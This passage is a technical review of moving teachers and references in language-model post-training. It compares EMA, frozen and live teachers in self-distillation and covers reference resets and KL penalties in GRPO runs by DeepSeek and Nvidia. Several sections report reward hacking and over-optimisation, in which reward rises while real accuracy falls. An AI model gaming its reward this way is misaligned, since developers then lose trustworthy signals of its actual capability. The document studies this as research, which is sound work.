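Shenfeld and colleagues compared three choices of teacher weights. A frozen copy of the initial model gave stable training but a weaker student, because the teacher didn't reflect what the student had learned. Training diverged when the live weights were the teacher. They attribute this to small random changes in token probabilities, which feed back through the teacher and grow. An EMA teacher gave stable training and the best final performance. They tried τ = 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 for the EMA.

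Hübotter and colleagues made the same comparison for SDPO, with Qwen3-8B on 131 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench v6. The table gives the accuracy over the first 90 steps, with standard errors from three runs:

| Teacher | Best accuracy (%) | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Live | 36.1 ± 1.6 | 29.8 ± 1.3 |
| Frozen | 48.8 ± 0.7 | 44.4 ± 0.2 |
| EMA, τ = 0.01 | 49.3 ± 0.3 | 45.3 ± 0.2 |
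| Trust-region | 50.6 ± 0.9 | 45.6 ± 0.2 |

The untrained model solved 27.9%, so the run with the live teacher learned something before it diverged. Replacing the live teacher with a frozen one gained almost 13 points, and letting the teacher move slowly gained at most another 2. If the EMA update happens once per step and the student moves at a steady rate, then after 90 steps the initial weights still make up 40% of the teacher, and the teacher has moved about a third as far as the student.

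A frozen teacher's targets also improve during training, because its prompt contains new feedback and new solutions from the student. This may be how the student reached 48.8% under a frozen teacher, even though the initial teacher solved only about 42% of the problems.

The trust-region teacher mixes the live teacher's log-probabilities with those of the initial model, with the extra information in both prompts:

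$$\log q = \rho \log \pi_0(\cdot|x,c) + (1-\rho)\log \pi_\theta(\cdot|x,c) + \text{const}$$

Hübotter and colleagues derive the teacher q by maximising the average of log(π_θ/π₀) under q, subject to a limit on the KL divergence of q from the initial teacher π₀. With the log-ratio as the reward, this is the penalised objective of preference tuning, so the solution has the same exponential form, with 1 − ρ in place of 1/β. They fix ρ instead of the KL limit, so the teacher can still diverge further from the initial teacher if the student moves far enough.

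This formula is the pull-back towards the initial model from the theory of moving references, which limits the accumulated tilt to 1/ρ times the tilt that a frozen teacher gives. With ρ = 0.99, as in the experiments, that limit is only 1.01 times. The formula therefore does not clearly explain why the trust-region teacher would do better than the frozen one, and three runs are too few to conclude much from a gap of 1.8 points in best accuracy.

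### Search agents and privacy norms

The difference between a live and a delayed teacher was also large for models that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. In *Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?*, Yang, Meng and Wen (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Base with a teacher whose prompt included a successful attempt at the same question. With a live teacher, the share of correct answers stayed near zero for much of the run. The quality of the model's output collapsed, and it fell back on stock patterns of reasoning and searching that hardly depended on the question.

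Once the success rate falls, this method has trouble recovering, because the teacher needs a correct attempt from the same group of five. If attempts succeed independently, 41% of groups contain a correct attempt at a 10% success rate, but only 5% do at a 1% success rate. The fraction of attempts that provided a usable training signal declined during these runs.

Both a frozen teacher and an EMA teacher with τ = 0.05 stabilised training after an initial dip, but the student recovered faster and finished higher with the EMA teacher. That student averaged 20.6% on seven question sets, up from 11.4% before training. GRPO reached 34.8%, so self-distillation was not competitive on this task even with a stable teacher.

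*It Takes Two* (2026) applies self-distillation to privacy, training assistants to use the personal details that a task requires and withhold the rest. It builds two teachers from the same model by giving them different prompts. One prompt contains reasons for disclosing the permitted details, and the other contains reasons for withholding the forbidden ones. The student minimises the average of its KL divergences from the two teachers, which favours responses to which both assign high probability.

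With an EMA teacher, 55.3% of the responses from Qwen3-4B-Instruct met both requirements, up from 36.2% before training. Turning off the EMA updates lowered the figure to 47.1%. A fixed teacher with 32 billion parameters gave 51.2%, so a small teacher updated along with the student did better than a much larger fixed one. When the small teacher was left out of date, the score for withholding forbidden details fell from 85.2% to 74.0%, while the score for including necessary ones rose by about a point.

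*UniSD* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied the update rate, training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct once per setting on ScienceQA, a set of science questions. The untrained model's accuracy was 81.5%. Training raised it to 82.6% with a slow teacher (τ = 0.01) and lowered it to 80.4% with a fast one (τ = 0.50), though these differences are small for single runs. Over six benchmarks, the EMA teacher raised the average from 67.9% to 72.5%. Another variant, which gives less weight to responses that several teacher prompts score differently, reached the same average, so the gain isn't specific to moving averages.

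### Mathematics, where the frozen teacher did better

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found the opposite ranking on mathematics. They applied SDPO to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and included a correct solution in the teacher's prompt. An EMA teacher with τ = 0.05 shortened the answers faster than a frozen teacher did and reduced accuracy more.

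Self-distillation reduced accuracy even when the teacher was frozen, and the moving teacher made the problem worse. With full solutions in the frozen teacher's prompt, accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition fell by about 40%, while GRPO raised it from 54.7% to 56.0%.

Kim and colleagues trace the problem to confidence. They gave the model different amounts of help on 100 problems and counted words that signal uncertainty, such as "wait", "hmm" and "perhaps":

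| Extra information in the prompt | Accuracy (%) | Length (tokens) | Uncertainty words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without its reasoning | 78 | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Solution rewritten by the model with help | 95 | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution with its reasoning | 98 | 1,873 | 8.8 |

A model given the solution has little need to express doubt or try alternatives. A student that learns this style loses a way of catching its own mistakes, which it needs when it solves new problems without the solution. In a separate test, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers written with full solutions in the prompt, and its AIME 2024 accuracy fell from 54.8% to 20.2%. Fine-tuning on 800 correct answers written without the solutions lowered it only to 51.0%.

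They also ran GRPO with a penalty on ten words that express uncertainty. The answers became shorter and less accurate, though the decline was milder than under SDPO. This supports the idea that the loss of expressions of doubt helped cause SDPO's decline, but penalising such words may also disrupt reasoning in other ways. Shenfeld and colleagues saw a less harmful form of the same imitation, in which some students began answers with phrases like "Based on the text..." when their prompt contained no text.

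### The confidence feedback loop

Kim and colleagues attribute the extra damage from a moving teacher to a feedback loop. The student learns to give more confident answers, and the teacher inherits the student's weights. The teacher also has the solution in its prompt, which makes it even more confident, so the student then has a more confident target to match.

The 1 + τt rule gives an idea of how quickly this could happen. Suppose the student expresses doubt at some point in a solution with a probability of 20%, and having the solution in the prompt always halves the odds. If the student keeps up with the teacher, then after 100 steps:

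| τ | Times the odds have halved | Probability of expressing doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (frozen) | 1 | 11% |
| 0.01 | 2 | 5.9% |
| 0.05 | 6 | 0.4% |

When Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode with a frozen teacher, its answers shortened sharply at first and then lengthened slightly. They suggest that the teacher is more likely to express doubt when the solution in its prompt is shorter, because shorter solutions contain less information.

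The loss may also add to the student's confidence. Suppose the student gives an option a probability of 60%, and two equally common pieces of feedback move the teacher to 90% and 30%. These average 60%, so the feedback as a whole gives no reason to change, and a forward KL loss would leave the student at 60%. The reverse KL loss in the formula above averages the log-odds instead, so the student settles at 66%. It would stay there with a frozen teacher, but with a moving teacher it would reach 96% after ten rounds if the feedback kept shifting the odds by the same factors. Shenfeld and colleagues got their best results with forward KL, and Hübotter and colleagues found a symmetric divergence more stable.

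### What separates the cases

Five studies compare a moving teacher with a frozen one. The scores before training come from different tests, so they are only a rough guide to how much each model had left to learn:

| Study | Task | Score before training (%) | Better teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues | New skills from demonstrations | 30–43 | EMA |
| Hübotter and colleagues | Programming | 27.9 | EMA, narrowly |
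| Yang and colleagues | Questions with search | 11.4 | EMA |
| *It Takes Two* | Privacy norms | 36.2 | EMA |
| Kim and colleagues | Competition mathematics | 54.8 | Frozen |

A moving teacher helps by passing on what the student has learned. The student had little to learn in the mathematics experiment, where even GRPO gained only about a point on AIME 2024. The search model started out weak, so its initial teacher was weak too, and an updated teacher could provide much better training targets.

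The update rate alone does not explain the split. With one update per step at τ = 0.05, the initial weights' share of the teacher falls to 0.6% after 100 steps, about the length of a run by Kim and colleagues. The search runs used the same τ for up to 200 steps, which leaves almost nothing of the initial weights, yet the EMA teacher beat the frozen one in those runs. Within a single task, though, slower updates seem safer, as the ScienceQA sweep and the failures of live teachers both suggest.

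The information given to the teacher probably matters more. Even with a frozen teacher, removing the reasoning from the solutions reduced the loss of accuracy on mathematics. Shenfeld and colleagues used medical demonstrations without written reasoning to train Olmo-3-7B-Think, another model that reasons at length. Its accuracy rose from 31.2% to 43.7%, and its responses became only 9% shorter. Their standard method uses an EMA teacher, so a moving teacher does not always destroy long reasoning.

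Adding information to the teacher's prompt can also make the student's outputs less varied. When Hübotter and colleagues added the student's own attempt, the student's entropy fell from 0.38 to 0.23 and its accuracy from 48.3% to 44.5%. This is a step towards concentration collapse, and it happened without any change in how the teacher's weights moved.

The tests also differ. The LiveCodeBench experiments train and evaluate on the same 131 problems, and the chemistry questions in the SDPO experiments fall into six main types. With τ = 0.05 and settings tuned for the task, Olmo3-7B-Instruct reached 80.0% on chemistry with SDPO, compared with 67.7% with GRPO, and SDPO's answers were up to 11 times shorter. A model trained on a few kinds of problem may not need to express much doubt. Kim and colleagues trained on about 14,000 varied problems and tested on others. When they cut the training set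 to 128 problems or fewer, SDPO quickly reached high training scores with much shorter answers, but its accuracy on unfamiliar problems fell.

Hübotter and colleagues did check whether SDPO caused losses in other abilities. After training on the programming problems, the average score on four measures of those abilities fell from 43.5% to 42.4%, a smaller drop than after GRPO. None of the four was a competition mathematics test like those on which Kim and colleagues found losses.

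All five studies use an outside signal, whether expert demonstrations, program tests, known answers or labels for private details. This signal keeps the teacher's information accurate, much as real rewards keep correcting a target network. But the mathematics solutions were also correct, and the model still got worse. Even when the information in the teacher's prompt is correct, the distillation loss doesn't measure whether the student can solve the problem without it.

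Adding a reward for the student's own answers would measure it, but results so far are mixed. Hübotter and colleagues combined SDPO with GRPO, which helped a model with 0.6 billion parameters and slightly hurt one with 8 billion. When Yang and colleagues added GRPO to self-distillation for search, both the training success rate and the validation score declined. They attribute this to the teacher's inconsistent targets interfering with learning from the reward.

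## Reports from long training runs

The controlled tests of reference resets ran for up to 1,500 steps. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a reasoning model for 10,400 steps, and Nvidia trained a small one for about 16,000 GPU-hours, or about three weeks on the 32 GPUs it used. Both teams replaced the reference policy repeatedly, because a fixed reference can eventually penalise improvements in a run that long.

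### DeepSeek-R1's 400-step schedule

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the longest of these runs. The team trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with GRPO, starting from a base model with no fine-tuning on example responses. The reward came from simple rules that checked the final answer and the format. Every 400 steps, the team replaced the reference model with the latest policy, which divided the run into 26 rounds. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

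*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a preprint, explains its schedule for replacing the reference in an appendix. Training a model to produce long chains of reasoning can take thousands of steps, during which the policy can move far from the initial reference. Replacing the reference was meant to balance exploration against stability. This rationale supports the schedule but doesn't measure its effect.

The penalty was also weak to begin with, at β = 0.001. GRPO estimates the KL divergence at each sampled token as u − ln u − 1, where u = π_ref/π. Taking the gradient shows that the penalty changes the weight of a sampled token from its advantage A to

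$$A + \beta\,(u - 1)$$

Advantages are typically around 1 in size. The penalty adds the following to them:

| Token's probability, compared with the reference | u | Change in weight at β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as likely | 0.1 | −0.0009 |
| A tenth as likely | 10 | +0.009 |
| A thousandth as likely | 1,000 | +0.999 |

The penalty does little to stop a token from becoming more common, because its downward push can never exceed β. When a token has become very rare, the penalty pushes its probability up strongly, but only the few times the policy still samples it. These figures understate the penalty's effect somewhat, because random advantages cancel over many samples and the penalty does not. Still, a fixed reference at this β would have left R1-Zero a lot of freedom, so the replacements may have mattered less than their number suggests.

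Where the reward was easy to exploit, DeepSeek's team limited over-optimisation by restricting how long the model trained on it, rather than relying on the penalty. A later training stage for the final model, DeepSeek-R1, lasted 1,700 steps and also used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety. Guo and colleagues included the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps, the length of one round between reference replacements, because they found that more training on them could lead to reward hacking. Limiting the length of training also limits how far a moving reference can shift.

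### Nvidia's eight runs

Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that already reasoned at length. They trained it on mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instructions, all with rewards that a program can compute. (ProRL, another 2025 paper from some of the same researchers, also concerns prolonged training.) They used GRPO with β = 0.0001, a tenth of DeepSeek's value, and stepped in whenever progress stalled:

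| Run | Change at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All tasks except instructions, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens | Scores rose, then became unstable and fell |
| 2 | Hard reset, same settings | Scores rose again |
| 3 | Instruction-following tasks join the mix | Responses suddenly grew longer, as the model repeated answers and failed to stop |
| 4–5 | Penalty for responses that do not end properly | Responses became somewhat shorter, and scores levelled off |
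| 6–7 | 32 responses per prompt instead of 16, with two hard resets | Scores and response lengths rose |
| 8 | Limit of 16,000 tokens, 16 responses per prompt | Slight gains in hard mathematics, larger ones elsewhere |

In this recipe, a hard reset both sets the reference to a recent copy of the policy and clears the optimiser's memory of past gradients.

The clearest case for a hard reset comes from the end of Run 1. When the team continued that run with the same settings, its score on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, dropped sharply. Run 2 used the same settings after a hard reset, and its scores improved. In other cases, scores levelled off while the KL divergence from the reference suddenly jumped.

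A few unusual tokens can produce such a jump even if the model has not changed broadly, because the estimate u − ln u − 1 grows almost in proportion to u when u is large. A token that is 22,000 times more likely under the reference than under the live model adds as much to the total as 4.7 million tokens that are each 10% more likely under the reference.

Liu and colleagues attribute the stalls to the KL term, which they say increasingly dominates the loss and makes the policy updates smaller. But the size of a loss term is a poor measure of its effect on the updates. In GRPO, the advantages in a group add up to zero, so the reward part of the loss stays close to zero however strongly it pushes the probabilities of individual tokens up or down. A small KL term can exceed it without having much influence on the gradient. The penalty did have some effect in a separate comparison. Plain GRPO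 without a penalty quickly concentrated its probability on a narrow set of outputs, and adding a penalty with β = 0.0001 reduced this.

### Two changes in one reset

Clearing the optimiser's memory could explain the recovery even if the new reference had no effect. The optimiser, a version of Adam, divides each weight's update by the square root of a running average of its past squared gradients. At the usual settings, this average is an EMA with τ = 0.001. Suppose a weight normally has gradients of size 1 and then receives one of size 100. The average jumps from 1 to about 11, and later updates shrink to about 30% of their normal size. After 1,000 more updates, they are still less than half of normal. Clearing the memory restores the normal size almost at once. Many training programs cap the size of gradients, which would make this effect smaller, but it is still likely in a run that has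 just had a KL spike.

The new reference could also explain the recovery. It sets u to 1 for every token, so the penalty vanishes and the rare tokens behind a spike no longer receive large weights. To separate the two explanations, the team needed to continue Run 1 in four ways: with a new reference, with a cleared optimiser, with both and with neither. They report only the last two. If Run 2 began from a copy of the weights saved before the Codeforces score fell, returning to that copy also explains part of the recovery.

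The later resets are even harder to interpret because the team changed other settings at the same time. For example, the two resets in Runs 6 and 7 came with twice as many responses per prompt, which makes the estimated advantages less noisy.

Liu and colleagues report that the whole recipe raised scores on the tasks it trained for, with average gains over the starting model of 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Part of the logic puzzle gain came from better formatting, since the starting model often put its answers in the wrong kind of tag. The gains on some tests may also be slightly too high, because the team decided when to intervene using scores on parts of the final evaluation benchmarks.

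### A moving reference for shorter reasoning

In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) trained models to reason more briefly by multiplying the reward for a correct answer by γ^n, where n is the number of reasoning tokens. They worried that a policy that changed too quickly would learn to stop early and forget how to reason, so they penalised its distance from a reference that they reset to the current policy at regular intervals.

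Models trained this way used fewer tokens without losing accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 7B averaged 170 tokens per response instead of 218, and its accuracy stayed at 91.1%. The comparison doesn't show what the moving reference contributed, because Ayoub and colleagues used the same reset interval and β with and without discounting, choosing the values that gave the best accuracy without it.

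A moving reference can slow the shift towards short answers, but whether stopping early increases the reward depends on the discount. Suppose a model can answer in 400 reasoning tokens and be right 90% of the time, or in 100 tokens and be right 70% of the time. At γ = 0.999, the average reward is 0.60 for the long answer and 0.63 for the short one, so training favours the less accurate answer. At γ = 0.9995, the averages are 0.74 and 0.67, so training favours the long answer. Resetting the reference does not change these rewards. In the experiments, too, discounting more heavily eventually reduced accuracy.

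Ayoub and colleagues refer readers to trust-region DPO and to TRL, Hugging Face's training library, for details of the reference update. So the method has spread from offline tuning into software for online reinforcement learning. Swift's synchronisation option dates from May 2025, according to its *GRPO* page. In EasyDeL, another library, the option is off by default. If users switch it on, it mixes the two models every 64 steps with a weight of 0.9 by default.

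The reference lags by about 39 steps on average if that 0.9 is the live model's share, and by about 610 if it is the old reference's share. Papers use both conventions, so users need to check the code before copying a setting.

Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* defines the logged KL as the average divergence between the model and the reference model. Synchronisation updates the reference model during training, so the logged KL no longer measures drift from the starting model.

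### When the best checkpoint is the reference

Over-optimisation can occur even when the reward comes from an exact check of the answer. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with no KL penalty. Its reward on the training problems kept rising, while its accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked and then declined. Although the reward was correct throughout, the model was learning habits that worked on problems it had seen but failed on new ones.

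They then resumed training from the best checkpoint, at step 140, using it as the reference and trying different penalties. With β between 0.001 and 0.1, accuracy improved briefly and then fell anyway. With β = 1, it neither fell nor improved. The original base model was a worse reference, and performance deteriorated rapidly with it.

Huang and colleagues blame the direction of the KL divergence. The reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref), penalises a policy for producing responses the reference would not, but does little to stop it from dropping responses the reference would produce. Suppose a policy produces only a subset of the reference's responses, which together have a tenth of the reference's probability, and keeps their relative proportions. The reverse KL is then ln 10, or about 2.3, while the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), is infinite. The reverse KL penalty is 0.23 points of reward at β = 0.1 and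 only 0.0023 at β = 0.001. In their measurements, raising β reduced the reverse KL sharply and the forward KL much less.

This explanation is incomplete, because their main tests used GRPO's usual estimator, whose average gradient is that of the forward KL, so on average the penalty should have preserved the abandoned solutions. It may have failed because the weight β(u − 1) applies only to what the policy samples. A line of reasoning that has become 10,000 times rarer would get a strong push upwards if it were sampled, but that may never happen during a training run. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern with an estimator that has the correct reverse-KL gradient, which also suggests that the direction of the KL is not the whole problem.

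Their remedy fits the sampling explanation. For each problem, ARMOR adds a correct response written by the reference to the group that the policy learns from, so old solutions stay in the training data even when the policy no longer produces them. It also optimises a mixture of the policy and the reference. Starting from the best checkpoints of the earlier runs, ARMOR raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 15.2% to 18.1% for this model and from 28.1% to 34.5% for Qwen3-8B-Base. (They picked checkpoints by their AIME 2024 scores, so the 2025 competition is the fairer test.)

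ARMOR reached higher accuracy when its reference was reset every 80, 120 or 160 steps than when it was never reset. The quality of the copied policy also mattered. When Huang and colleagues started ARMOR from step 200, after the decline had begun, it recovered but reached a lower peak than it did from step 140. A fixed schedule like DeepSeek's copies the current policy even if it has already started to get worse. Checking accuracy on unseen problems before each reset would avoid this.

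### Recipes with no penalty

Many recent recipes for reasoning models have no KL penalty. DAPO, which Huang and colleagues used as their baseline, removes it. So does Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO for which Hugging Face lists a configuration with β = 0. Lambert describes the same trend in models that use tools in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training. The GLM-5 team dropped the penalty to speed up learning, and Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference policy.

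One argument for dropping the penalty is that models trained to reason at length naturally move away from where they started. Liu and colleagues at Nvidia accept this for base models, which need to change more, but not for a model that can already reason well. PPO usually subtracts the penalty from the reward at every token, so it adds up over a response. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that this can discourage long answers. If every token has a divergence of 0.01, the total penalty is 10β for a 1,000-token response and 100β for a 10,000-token response, even though the divergence per token is the same.

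Lambert's main reason is that checkable rewards are much harder to over-optimise than learned ones. In his lecture, he shows a run of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained for about a million episodes without a KL penalty. The reward climbed, while the KL from the reference first rose and then fluctuated. Removing the penalty does not always make a model drift without limit, although nothing in the objective prevents it.

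A more pressing problem for agents that use tools is that the software that generates responses often differs slightly from the software that trains the model, and responses may come from weights several updates old. These differences add up over long interactions. Lambert's team found that training of their terminal agent, TMax, became less stable when interactions went beyond 10 turns, while runs with fewer than 5 turns did not have this problem. A small KL penalty made the collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, so they left it out. Newer methods instead ignore tokens on which the generating and training models disagree too much.

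These methods limit the gap between the live policy and the one that generated the data, much as the proximal policy does in PPO-EWMA. They are not designed to keep the model near its starting point. According to the theory, a reference that is reset throughout a run doesn't keep it there either, so the choice between resets and no penalty mostly affects speed and stability.

### Behaviour outside the reward

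DeepSeek's and Nvidia's results show that teams can move the reference many times in a long run and still get large gains on tasks with checkable answers, but not that the same run with a fixed reference would have done worse. Teams also have little reason to write up a schedule that failed. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes the published record as the small fraction of runs that worked, though his book includes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

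High scores on checkable tasks can also hide changes that the reward does not cover. R1-Zero's reasoning became hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. Guo and colleagues suspect that the mixing came from the base model's training data, which was mostly in those two languages. If so, a fixed reference might not have prevented it. For DeepSeek-R1, they added a reward for using one language consistently, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance. Adding a reward works when developers have noticed the problem and can measure it.

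General tests can detect some changes that mathematics scores miss. Huang and colleagues tested their models on science questions (GPQA) and broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro). When they applied ARMOR to DAPO, both scores rose by 2 to 6 points. When they applied it to QAE, another training method, both scores fell by 1 to 2 points while the mathematics average improved.

Distance from the initial model may give an earlier warning. Lambert cites *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026), which found that a model's KL divergence from its initial version, measured on the new task, predicts how much it forgets of its other abilities (R² = 0.96). This is the forward KL, so a team could estimate it at each checkpoint by scoring one saved set of the initial model's responses, even after replacing the reference many times.
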